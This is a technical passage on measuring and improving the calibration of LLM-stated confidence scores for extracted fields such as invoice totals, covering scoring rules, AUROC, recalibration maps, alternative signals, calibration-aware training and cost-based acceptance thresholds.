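A scoring rule is *proper* if the best average result comes from stating the true probability. It is *strictly proper* if no other number does as well. Suppose a total has a true probability p of being correct and the model states c. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the squared term is smallest when c = p. Any other number adds an average penalty of (c − p)². B reports 0.70 on totals that are right 40.3 percent of the time, which adds an average penalty of 0.088 per total.

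Many natural-looking penalties fail this test. For example, the absolute difference |c − y| has an expected value of p + c(1 − 2p), which falls as c rises whenever p is above 0.5. A model would therefore minimize its expected penalty by stating 100 percent confidence in a total that has a 60 percent chance of being right. A team that trained or selected models by this penalty would reward overconfidence.

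ECE isn't proper either, because giving every total a confidence equal to the overall accuracy already yields a perfect ECE of zero. Giving correct totals higher confidence than incorrect ones can't improve on that score.

#### What the Brier score misses

A low Brier score may only mean that the documents are easy. If 95 percent of values are correct, a constant confidence of 0.95 gets a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than B's 0.119, without distinguishing any record from another. The evaluator should therefore also publish the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the share of correct values in the same data. B's Brier score is 25 percent lower than that of its constant.

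*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used a baseline of this kind, 0.1875, the result of stating 25 percent when guessing among four options. Five of its fifteen models did worse. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right on 82.7 percent of the questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human tester scored 0.105 with an accuracy of only 70.5 percent. Stating 70.5 percent for every answer would have scored about 0.21, so the tester must have been good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study calls the model with the lowest Brier score the best calibrated, but that score may instead reflect better resolution, because the Brier score combines the two.

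### Log loss

Log loss is another strictly proper scoring rule, with a much harsher penalty for confident errors:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)].

For a record with confidence c, the log loss is −ln c if the record is correct and −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. If the record has probability p of being correct, the expected loss is −p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c). The slope of this expression with respect to c is zero only at c = p, where the expected loss is lowest.

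Log loss is 0.500 for score A and 0.362 for score B, so B is also better on this measure. The 21 errors at 0.99 are 2 percent of the records but account for 27 percent of B's total log loss. Replacing B's 0.99 values with 0.999 would raise its log loss to 0.404 but barely change its Brier score.

If B wrote 1.00, a single wrong record with that score would make its log loss infinite, because −ln(0) has no finite value. This is a practical problem for confidence fields, since some models write 100 percent for most of their answers. Evaluators usually cap the scores, for example at 0.999, but then the result depends on the cap. For B at 1.00, lowering the cap from 0.999 to 0.99 would lower the log loss from 0.404 to 0.362. Log loss is most useful when near-certain errors are exceptionally harmful, and anyone who reports it should state the cap.

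### AUROC and ties

AUROC compares every correct record with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the correct record scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

The 800 correct totals and 200 wrong ones form 160,000 correct-wrong pairs. Score A ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. Score B gives the correct total a higher score in 679 × 179 = 121,541 pairs and ties 35,918, so its AUROC is 0.87.

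*SanSi* (2026) states that a tie counts as one half. This rule matters a lot when a field takes few values. Counting B's ties as losses would give an AUROC of 0.76, and counting them as wins would give 0.98. For score A, the same mistakes would give 0 and 1. Rounding can also change the AUROC by creating ties. Rounding B's scores to one decimal place would turn them into 1.0 and 0.7 and leave the AUROC unchanged, but scores of 0.97 and 0.99 would both become 1.0 and could no longer be distinguished.

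AUROC does not depend on the level of the scores. Dividing all of B's scores by ten would leave its AUROC at 0.87, even though no score would be above 0.10. AUROC also requires outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gave partial credit for partly correct answers, so it had to split the grades into right and wrong at 0.5 before computing AUROC.

### Error against coverage

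A payment team wants to know how many errors it will pass if it accepts the highest-scoring records without review. To draw this curve, the evaluator sorts the records from the highest score to the lowest and computes

error at coverage k/N = wrong records among the top k / k.

| Coverage | Error with score A | Error with score B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 3.0% |
| 85% | 20% | 13.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

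The company could use score B to accept 700 totals without review, 21 of them wrong, but with score A it would have to accept everything, review everything, or pick records at random.

Only B's points at 70 and 100 percent come from the score itself. The point at 85 percent assumes that the software picks 150 of the 300 records scored 0.70 at random. If it kept tied records in file order, and the clean PDFs came first, the curve would make the score look better than it is. The evaluator should mark the coverage levels that the score can produce.

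Some studies summarise the curve by its average height, called the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The AURC is 0.20 for score A and about 0.059 for score B. Even a perfect ranking would get 0.021, because a company that accepts more than 800 totals has to accept some wrong ones. Like the Brier score, AURC depends on the overall error rate. It also averages over coverage levels that the company may never use. A company that plans to accept about 70 percent of its records can learn more from the error rate at that level. The choice of level depends on costs, which are discussed later.

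### Opposite errors in two groups

Suppose half of the 1,000 totals come from long-standing suppliers and 90 percent of those are correct, while the other half come from new suppliers and only 70 percent are correct. Score A is 0.80 for both groups. Its overall ECE is still 0, but it is 10 points too low for the long-standing suppliers and 10 points too high for the new ones. If the company relies on the score, it will review too many invoices from long-standing suppliers and too few from new ones.

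The same can happen between field types, as with the vendor names and totals earlier, or between customers of the same extraction service. A customer that sends mostly photographs can get badly overconfident scores while the service's vendor truthfully reports good calibration across all its customers. In *ConfidenceBench*, most models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. Questions with unknowable answers caused most of the miscalibration, because models stated 25 percent confidence on them but answered correctly far more often.

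Pooling groups can also make the ranking look better than it is. A score that is 0.90 for every invoice from a long-standing supplier and 0.70 for every invoice from a new one could be calibrated in both groups and have an overall AUROC of 0.66, but its AUROC within each group would be 0.5. A clerk could use it to decide which suppliers to check, but not which of a supplier's invoices to check.

The evaluator should repeat the main measurements for each field type and each important group of documents or customers. Small groups will have wide intervals. With 20 groups, about one is expected to fall outside its 95 percent interval by chance, even if the score is calibrated in all of them. It helps to choose the groups before looking at the results and to confirm any surprising gap on new records.

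### Missing and malformed numbers

Some records have no usable score, because the field is null, the number is outside the scale or the JSON is broken. Studies treat these cases differently:

- *Humanity's Last Exam* counts a missing confidence as 100 percent.
- *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* computes accuracy over all responses but the confidence measures only over those with a valid score.
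- *ObjexMT* excludes records with invalid JSON and moves out-of-range numbers to the nearest end of the scale.
- Kim and Kang take the first number between 0 and 1 if they can't find the label, and drop the answer if there is none. They kept at least 89.8 percent of the answers in every test.
- Karmakar and Chatterjee exclude the whole combination of model, task and prompt from their averages if fewer than 80 percent of its replies contain a readable number.
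- *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) computes ECE only over questions that the model chose to answer.

The choice can change the result considerably. Suppose the model returns `null` instead of 0.70 for 100 of score B's 300 doubtful totals, and 30 of those 100 are correct.

| Treatment of missing scores | Records counted | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 900 | 0.070 |
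| Count them as 0 | 1,000 | 0.093 |
| Count them as 1 | 1,000 | 0.133 |

Leaving out the records with no confidence number gives the best calibration figure, because most of the totals in those records were wrong. This selection is hard to notice if a study reports only the final ECE. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) computes one of its calibration errors on only 74 to 76 percent of the outputs, but it reports those percentages, so readers can take them into account.

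For a company, the most useful way to handle records without a confidence score is to treat them as its software does. If the software sends them to a clerk, they count as reviewed records on the coverage curve. The evaluator shouldn't invent probabilities for them in the calibration measures, but should report how many there were and how many of their values were correct.

### Measures tied to decisions

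ECE counts a calibration gap in proportion to its size, whether or not the gap would change a decision. Researchers have proposed other measures based on the consequences of trusting a score.

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduced *decision calibration*, which requires that the predictions let people work out the expected loss from their decisions. Score B fails this. A company that accepted all 1,000 totals would expect 97 errors from the scores but get 200. If it accepted only those at 0.99, it would expect 7 and get 21. For a yes-or-no event, *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that a score meets this requirement for every relative weighting of the two kinds of error exactly when it is calibrated in the ordinary sense. For an event like "the total matches the print", decision calibration is therefore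 more a reason to care about ordinary calibration than a separate test.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines *calibration decision loss* (CDL) as the largest loss that miscalibration can cause in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. For each decision, the loss is how much more people would get if each score were replaced by its observed frequency than they get by trusting the scores as they are.

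In one example, a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance of rain on half the days and 60 percent on the other half. It rains on 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50 percent loses nothing from this miscalibration, because corrected forecasts of 20 and 80 percent would lead to the same choices.

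Whether Score B's miscalibration causes a loss likewise depends on the cutoff. If the company accepts totals with at least a 90 percent chance of being correct and holds the rest for review, the loss is zero, because the stated 0.99 and the observed 0.97 are both above the cutoff, and the stated 0.70 and the observed 0.40 are both below it. Suppose instead that the company earns one point for each correct total it accepts and each wrong one it holds, which makes 0.50 the sensible cutoff. If it trusts the 0.70, it accepts 300 totals and earns 121 points on them. Holding them would earn 179, so the loss is 58 points over 1,000 records, or 0.058 per record. A cutoff exactly at 0.70, with payoffs to match, would raise the loss to 0.127.

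Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE,

so a very small ECE guarantees a small loss for every user. A large ECE doesn't imply a large loss. CDL is most informative for a vendor that doesn't know how its customers will use the scores. A company with one known decision can compute the loss for that decision directly.

Like ECE, CDL can't show which of two scores is better, because it compares each score only with a corrected version of itself. Score A's CDL is 0. At the 0.50 cutoff, the company accepts every total and earns 800 points under either score, yet only B has a loss. That 58-point loss is what the company could gain by correcting B, and it doesn't mean that A is the better score.

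Estimating CDL from data is also difficult. Bairaktari and colleagues give the example of a perfectly calibrated score that can take any value between 1/3 and 2/3. In a finite sample every value is different, so with hindsight one could assign each value its actual outcome, and the measured CDL is at least 1/9 however large the sample. Rounding the scores first solves this, because many records then share a value. The researchers propose *soft-binned* CDL, and prove that it limits the loss for people who round the scores in a suitable way and that it can be estimated from a sample at a nearly optimal rate. The problem is much less serious for a verbalized confidence field, which usually takes few values, than for token probabilities.

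The *Behavioral Alignment Score*, from *BAS* (2026), averages over decisions instead of taking the worst one. Accepting a correct answer scores 1, withholding an answer scores 0, and accepting a wrong one scores −t/(1 − t), so t is the break-even probability. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, a correct answer with confidence c scores c and a wrong one scores c + ln(1 − c). The expected score is highest when c is the true probability, so the measure is also proper. Score A gets 0.478 and score B gets 0.591, where higher is better. As in log loss, the logarithm penalizes near-certain errors very heavily. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports large negative scores for verbalized confidence and sampling agreement, because both gave near-maximal confidence to failed attempts.

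The average gives equal weight to every t, including values that no user has. For an invoice team with known costs, the coverage curve is easier to explain and shows the errors at the coverage level the team will use. These newer measures are most useful when many users with different costs rely on the same score.

### What an evaluator should publish

Kim and Kang and Karmakar and Chatterjee both end their studies with reporting checklists. For a confidence field in production, a minimum report would contain:

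- *The field's written specification*, with the marking rule, the exact prompt and schema, and the dates of the documents tested.
- *The number of records and documents*, how the team sampled them, and any weights.
- *Missing and malformed scores*: how many there were, how the evaluator treated them, and the accuracy of those records.
- *A table of distinct scores*, with the number of records, the share correct and an interval for each. This contains everything in the reliability diagram.
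- *The signed gap and ECE*, with the grouping rule.
- *The Brier score*, its three parts, and the score of a constant at the overall accuracy.
- *AUROC*, with ties counted as one half.
- *The error rate at each coverage level the score can produce*, with intervals.
- *The same results by field type and by important group*, including groups too small for a firm conclusion.

A report that compares two scores should compute both from the same records and give an interval for the difference between them. Karmakar and Chatterjee also recommend asking the model for its confidence in at least two ways and keeping its full text, so that readers can recompute the results if they prefer another measure or find a mistake in the parser.

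## Recalibrating the number or replacing it with another signal

In the invented test of 1,000 invoice totals, score B ranks the totals well, but its levels are too high. The company can keep the score and correct the levels, or look for another score that better separates right totals from wrong ones. Once clerks have collected outcomes, the correction takes almost no extra work, so it is worth trying first.

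### Fitting a correction

To recalibrate a score, a team takes records whose outcomes it knows and fits a function m, the *map*, which turns each raw score c into an estimate of how often records with that score are correct. It then freezes the map and tests it on other records. The map should be monotone, meaning that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score, because a dip in the middle of the scale is usually due to chance.

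Score B takes only two values, so its map has two entries: 0.99 becomes 0.97 and 0.70 becomes 0.40.

| Measure | Raw score B | Corrected score B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.119 | 0.093 |
| ECE | 0.103 | about 0 |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The order of the totals hasn't changed, so AUROC stays the same, while the Brier score loses its reliability part.

The ECE is zero because the map copies the observed shares from the same 1,000 totals, so it isn't evidence that the map works on new ones. Suppose clerks check 400 new totals. Of the 280 scored 0.99, 95 percent are right, and of the 120 scored 0.70, 45 percent are right. On these totals, the raw score has an ECE of 0.103 and the corrected score has an ECE of 0.029, which is the figure to publish.

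### Isotonic regression

A real confidence field takes more values, and their observed accuracy rarely rises steadily with the score. Isotonic regression finds the monotone map with the smallest squared error on the fitting records,

Σ (yᵢ − m(cᵢ))²,

where yᵢ is 1 if record i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The method goes through the scores from low to high. When a score has a lower accuracy than the one before it, the method merges the two groups and gives both their joint accuracy. If the merged group is now less accurate than the group before it, the method merges again. With 500 invented records:

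| Stated | Records | Correct | Observed | After one merge | After two merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 40 | 30 | 75% | 75% | 73% |
| 0.85 | 60 | 51 | 85% | 72.5% | 73% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 65 | 65% | 72.5% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 250 | 230 | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Records scored 0.90 were right less often than those scored 0.85, so the method pools the two groups, and 116 of the 160 records are correct, or 72.5 percent. That is below the 75 percent for records scored 0.80, so the method adds those too, which gives 146 correct out of 200, or 73 percent. The final column lists the recalibrated value for each score.

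Isotonic regression can merge different scores into ties, which can slightly reduce discrimination. When Kumar applied it to the classifier he had trained on invoice fields, ECE fell from 0.199 to 0.034 and the Brier score from 0.136 to 0.094, but AUROC also fell, from 0.928 to 0.926.

Rare scores are a bigger problem. If the model wrote 0.99 on only three records and all three were right, the map would turn 0.99 into 1.00. A team can avoid this by merging rare values with their neighbours before fitting the map. It also needs a rule for values that first appear after the fit, such as interpolating between the mapped values for 0.90 and 0.95 to handle 0.92.

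### Parametric maps

A parametric map has a fixed shape with a few adjustable numbers, so it needs fewer records. A common choice is a logistic curve,

m(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bL)), with L = ln(c / (1 − c)),

where L is the logarithm of the odds that the score implies. The team chooses a and b to minimise log loss on the fitting records. For score B, a is about −1.27 and b about 1.03, which gives 0.97 and 0.40 again. With only two raw values, the curve can match both exactly. With twenty values it smooths over them, which helps if the true relationship has roughly that shape and hurts if it doesn't. A raw score of 1.00 has infinite log odds, so the team has to cap it first.

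*Temperature scaling* adjusts only b and fixes a at zero. For a yes-or-no event, this can move scores towards or away from 0.50 but not across it. No positive b would turn B's 0.70 into 0.40, so temperature scaling can't correct the score's worst error. Many studies still use it because they apply it to probabilities over several labels, where the top label's probability can cross 0.50.

A team can also recalibrate confidence expressed in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) had models choose grades such as "Likely" or "Almost certain", then converted the grades to numbers using either a survey of 123 people or the accuracy observed for each grade on held-out questions. For GPT-4 on science questions, switching from the survey to observed accuracy cut the calibration error from 0.148 to 0.028. On trivia, the switch didn't help (the error went from 0.051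 to 0.056) because the survey values already fitted well.

### What a map cannot do

A map receives only the score, so two records with the same score always get the same corrected score. Any map would turn score A into another constant, which would be just as useless for ranking. If a model writes 0.95 almost every time, recalibration will make the average accurate but do little to separate correct records from incorrect ones. Likewise, no map can bring B's Brier score on the 1,000 totals below 0.093, because that would require separating good totals from bad ones within a group that has the same score.

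After recalibration, only the mapped score is calibrated, and the 0.70 in the JSON is as overconfident as before. The company should therefore store both numbers, along with the version of the map, and use a name like `p_total_matches_print` only for the mapped score.

The correction also holds only for the documents and model version that supplied the outcomes. In a second test, Kumar applied the invoice-trained classifier to 828 fields from shop receipts. It still ranked the fields fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.858, but ECE was 0.237. A new logistic map fitted on receipts reduced ECE to 0.025. Kumar calls this zero-shot, but the new map needed outcomes from receipts, and he doesn't report results for the unchanged invoice map.

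He suggests that about 165 labelled fields are enough for a new kind of document, but that looks too low. It is a fifth of the 828 fields, and his five-fold procedure would normally fit each map on the other four-fifths, or about 660.

### Other signals from the model

If the raw score ranks poorly, the company needs a different signal. Three of the candidates use the same model:

- *The token probability of the value.* The library *llm-structured-confidence* finds the tokens that belong to one JSON value and ignores the quotation marks and braces. This matters because the structural tokens are almost certain once a schema is in force, and an average over the whole record would mostly measure them.
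- *A follow-up question.* The software shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of "true". Researchers call this P(True).
- *Repeated sampling*, with agreement as the score.

*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares these signals with written confidence on the same inputs. It covers eleven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and five English text datasets with 3 to 151 possible labels. The tasks included sorting bank customers' requests, judging sentiment and checking whether evidence supports a claim. The models answered without writing out their reasoning.

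With a fixed list of labels, the software can do something that it can't do with an invoice total. It computes the probability of the complete text of every label and divides each by the sum:

p̂(y) = P(y) / Σ P(y′).

If "invoice" has a probability of 0.30, "credit note" 0.06 and "receipt" 0.04, the model answers "invoice" with a confidence of 0.75. Cook and Song call this constrained scoring. The averages below cover nine of the eleven models because their summary leaves out the two small Llama models.

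| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage in JSON, before the label | 0.618 | 0.217 | 0.241 |
| Percentage in JSON, after the label | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Five verbal grades in JSON, after the label | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Agreement over ten samples | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| P(True) | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Constrained label likelihood | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |

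Accuracy was about 72 percent in every row, so the methods give nearly the same answers with different confidence. Putting the number after the label, where it can depend on the label, improved the ranking by four points but barely changed the calibration.

The verbal grades have the lowest calibration error but rank answers less well than percentages written in the same position. Cook and Song set the grades at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. A model that usually answers "very confident" therefore gives most of its answers a confidence of 80 percent, which is close to the average accuracy. Some of the low calibration error may come from this choice of values.

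Label likelihood ranks answers far better than any confidence the models wrote, but its raw numbers are no better calibrated. Recalibration should help here because the ranking is already informative and only the levels are wrong. Cook and Song expect temperature scaling to help but did not test it. Without a correction, all six methods give poor probabilities. Giving every answer in a test that test's overall accuracy would have produced an average Brier score of at most 0.20, better than any row of the table.

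Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. Qwen 3.5 9B, scored with a variant that counts only the tokens at which labels diverge, reached an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.793. Cook and Song picked this combination after seeing the results, so it will probably do a little worse on new data. They also used only one prompt per method, and other wordings could change the ranking of results that are close.

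### Where token probabilities stop helping

Cook and Song's result applies most directly to fields with a fixed list of values, such as currency or document type, unlike an invoice total. On Kumar's invoices, token probability ranked the values barely better than written confidence, without the large advantage Cook and Song found.

Written reasoning also makes the token probability of the chosen option a poor indicator of whether that option is right. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen3 models reason in writing before choosing an option, and sampled 64 answers per question. In 95 to 99.9 percent of the answers, the chosen option had a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was right. The researchers then replaced the written reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to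 a different option. The models switched to that option in 92 to 100 percent of cases, again with a probability near 1. The reasoning settles the choice before the model writes it, so the token probability only measures how clearly the reasoning points to that option.

Goh and Mueller (2026) note in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* that Anthropic's models and certain reasoning models from OpenAI and Google don't expose token probabilities. Users of these models are left with written confidence, repeated sampling and outside checks.

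### The earlier case for written confidence

Tian and colleagues came to a more favourable view of written confidence in 2023. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions, and concluded that stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. For GPT-4, the calibration errors were:

| Questions | Model's probability | Stated, one guess | Stated, after four guesses |
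|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, helped most where the probability given for a single guess was badly calibrated. This requires one longer reply, and a team could try it on an invoice field by asking for the most likely alternative values.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Few services offered token probabilities in 2023, so Tian and colleagues estimated the "model's probability" from how often ten samples agreed. Cook and Song also found that written confidence beats agreement among ten samples on both ranking and calibration, but probabilities read directly from the model did best on ranking. The 2023 result was mainly about calibration. On the ranking measure that Tian and colleagues used, GPT-4's written confidence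 scored slightly below the sampling estimate on trivia (0.937 against 0.950) and above it on the other two sets.

The tasks differ too. Trivia is hard when the model doesn't remember the fact, and classification is hard when the text is ambiguous. Invoice extraction is hard mostly when the page is illegible or confusing, which neither study covers.

### Signals from the page

Kumar's classifier uses evidence from the page. His software has GPT-4o read each invoice twice. The first prompt requires a value for every field, which encourages the model to invent missing ones. The second requests whatever the document contains, which produces fewer inventions but misses values that are easy to overlook. A value that appears only in the first reading is therefore suspect. The software also uses ordinary text recognition to measure how legible each word is, and it measures how sharp the image is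 around the value and how far apart the two readings located it. The classifier combines 40 such measurements into one score.

| Measurements used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average token probability, no training | 0.705 |
| Token probabilities and their spread, trained | 0.880 |
| Text recognition only, trained | 0.896 |
| Everything except the second reading, trained | 0.911 |
| Everything, trained | 0.928 |

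Kumar concludes that document quality predicts errors better than the model's own uncertainty. The table supports this only weakly, since 0.896 and 0.880 are close and the test had only 267 fields. The largest improvement is from the first row to the second, where the classifier still uses only token probabilities but was trained on 1,072 fields with known outcomes. Much of the advantage over written confidence therefore comes from training on labelled documents, so a team with labels might get a good part of it without text recognition.

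Kumar reports a headline figure of 99.1 percent accuracy when the software accepts 80 percent of the fields, which can't be right as stated. Only 73.4 percent of the test fields were correct, so accepting 80 percent of them would give at most 92 percent accuracy, even with a perfect ranking. Elsewhere he gives 99.1 percent as the accuracy of the highest confidence band, which is possible.

Software can run simpler checks that need no classifier, such as whether the line items add up to the total, whether the supplier is in the company's database and whether the date is real. A failed check is evidence of an error even when the model wrote 0.98, but passing is weaker evidence that the value is correct, because a misread total can still be a plausible amount.

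### A second model as verifier

Goh and Mueller, who work for the vendor Cleanlab, use a language model to score another model's record. Their method, CONSTRUCT, sends this verifier five requests at once. Some ask about the whole record, some ask for a score for each field, and some ask it to list doubtful fields before it scores the record. Listed fields get a score of 0.1 and the others get 0.9. A field's final score is its average across the requests that cover individual fields. Goh and Mueller tried using the verifier's token probabilities instead of the fixed 0.1 and 0.9, but found them too overconfident and noisy.

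CONSTRUCT combines field scores into a record score using a harmonic mean, which low values dominate. For fields scored 0.99, 0.98, 0.16 and 0.03, the harmonic mean is 0.10, while the ordinary average is 0.54. The harmonic mean is useful for finding bad records, but neither average is the probability that the whole record is right.

Goh and Mueller report better error detection than existing techniques on records from five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They say their goal is detection, not calibration, so a company that wants probabilities would have to fit a calibration map to these scores too.

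### Training models to state calibrated numbers

Developers can also change the model, by making the confidence number count in its training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual right-or-wrong reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

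p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, this is highest when q equals p. It then equals p², which is larger for likelier answers, so the model also has an incentive to choose the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss brings the same problem back, even with the correctness term. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being correct, reported at 50 percent confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

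Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so that many questions were uncertain. They then tested it on six other question sets:

| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
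| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On the training task, the penalty almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On new tasks, it halved the error compared with ordinary training, to 0.21, which is still large. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration outside the training domain is often poor. The separate classifier came close in both columns, but it requires running a second large model.

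Yaldiz and colleagues studied the calibration of the probability a model gives its chosen option. Ordinary supervised training, which teaches the model to output the right option without reasoning, gave calibration errors of 4 to 9 points on the training tasks and 4 to 12 points on new ones. Reinforcement learning with reasoning was usually more accurate but had errors of 11 to 24 points on the training tasks. Their compromise keeps the reasoning and adds a term that pushes the options' probabilities towards equality whenever the answer is wrong. It reduced the errors to 7 to 16 points on the training tasks and 2 to 15 on new ones. With two options and an answer that is right 80 percent of the time, the added term's target is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 rather than the true 0.8, which may explain part of the remaining overconfidence.

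Training on sampling agreement takes less compute because it needs no reinforcement learning, but the result can be crude. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state how often ten samples of its answer were correct. The planned experiment failed. It used only questions that the model usually got right, so nearly every training example had a high number, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. In an unplanned second attempt with all 2,000 questions, the trained model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95 or 5 percent. Answers marked 95 were right 77.1 percent of the time, and those marked 5 were right 22.3 percent of the time. AUROC was 0.774 on new trivia questions but only 0.616 on a different test, and accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points. Replacing 95 with 77 and 5 with 22 would correct the confidence levels on trivia,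 but any other task would need its own replacement values.

### Models that return a probability for every label

Some models take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option instead of generating text. The company TypeSafe released a commercial model of this kind, Jev, in September 2026. According to *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), Jev handles multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions, and grades on an ordered scale. TypeSafe describes Jev's training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but has not published the details.

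Open versions use rewards related to Damani's. *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026), an audio model, uses a Brier-based reward with an extra term for ordered grades, so that missing by one grade is penalized less than missing by four. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reimplementation that samples an option and gives it a reward of 1 − p if it is right and −p if it is wrong, where p is the option's probability. On average, this moves the model in the direction that lowers the Brier score.

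On Cook and Song's five collections, Jev had an accuracy of 78.8 percent, an AUROC of 0.801 and an ECE of 0.086. The best open models roughly matched it on accuracy or on ranking, but none matched it on both. Nobody outside TypeSafe knows whether Jev's training data included these public collections, which would inflate its results.

Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed the 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release and found no accuracy advantage from the format itself over reading label probabilities from an ordinary language model. In the closest comparison, an ordinary model and a specialised one, both built on Qwen3-4B, had the same ECE of 0.050 after temperature scaling, with AUROCs of 0.950 and 0.972.

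The probabilities also depend on how the user writes the options. In one test that Tang and Zheng review, renaming yes-or-no options reversed 19.5 percent of one open model's decisions and 76.9 percent of another's. In another test they review, asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option and rescaling the answers gave much better calibration than asking it to choose among the options. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a method meant to correct such biases. The method estimates how much probability each label and position attracts regardless of the input, then applies temperature scaling.

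New kinds of input remain a weakness. Tang and Zheng report that when these models judge other systems' answers, their confidence is less informative on adversarial examples and on cases without a reference answer. Nearly all the early studies tested the same version of Jev, so nobody knows whether its calibration holds after an update. The closed list is also a risk, because the probabilities always add up to 1 over the options supplied. If an invoice is in Swiss francs and the list contains euros, dollars and pounds but not francs, one of those three will still look likely unless the list also includes "other".

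### The strongest commercial models

None of these studies measures the calibration of a confidence field written by one of the leading commercial models of 2026. Cook and Song, Damani, Yaldiz and Cacioli all used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Kumar used GPT-4o. Goh and Mueller tested newer models, but only for error detection and with scores from outside the record.

The nearest evidence comes from two studies. Dai and Wang found Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly overconfident, but on questions unlike invoice fields. Gurram found that Claude Sonnet 5's written confidence ranked receipt fields well. A good ranking doesn't show that the numbers are calibrated.

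## Setting a threshold and checking the decisions it produces

A company with a calibrated score still has to choose a threshold, the lowest score at which its software accepts a record without review. The right threshold depends on how much errors and reviews cost the company, which it can't learn by testing the model.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a correct acceptance costs nothing, a review costs r and a wrong acceptance costs w. If an invoice total has a probability p of being correct, accepting it costs (1 − p)w on average and reviewing it costs r. Accepting is at least as cheap when

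(1 − p)w ≤ r, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − r/w.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs as much as 5 reviews, the threshold is 0.80. At 10 reviews it is 0.90, the level Box suggests as a starting point, and at 100 reviews it is 0.99. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that setting the threshold this way minimises the expected cost if the probabilities are calibrated.

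Score B from the invented test gave 0.99 to 700 totals, of which 21 were wrong, and 0.70 to 300 totals, of which 179 were wrong. Recalibration changed these scores to 0.97 and 0.40. The table gives the cost of handling all 1,000 totals, measured in reviews:

| Cost of one error | Threshold | Accept everything | Review everything | Raw score B | Recalibrated score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
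| 3 | 0.67 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 363 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 405 | 405 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1,000 |

At an error cost of 5, both versions of the score accept the same 700 totals and send the other 300 to clerks. The 21 errors among the accepted totals cost 105 and the reviews cost 300, for a combined cost of 405. Accepting everything would cost 1,000, and so would reviewing everything.

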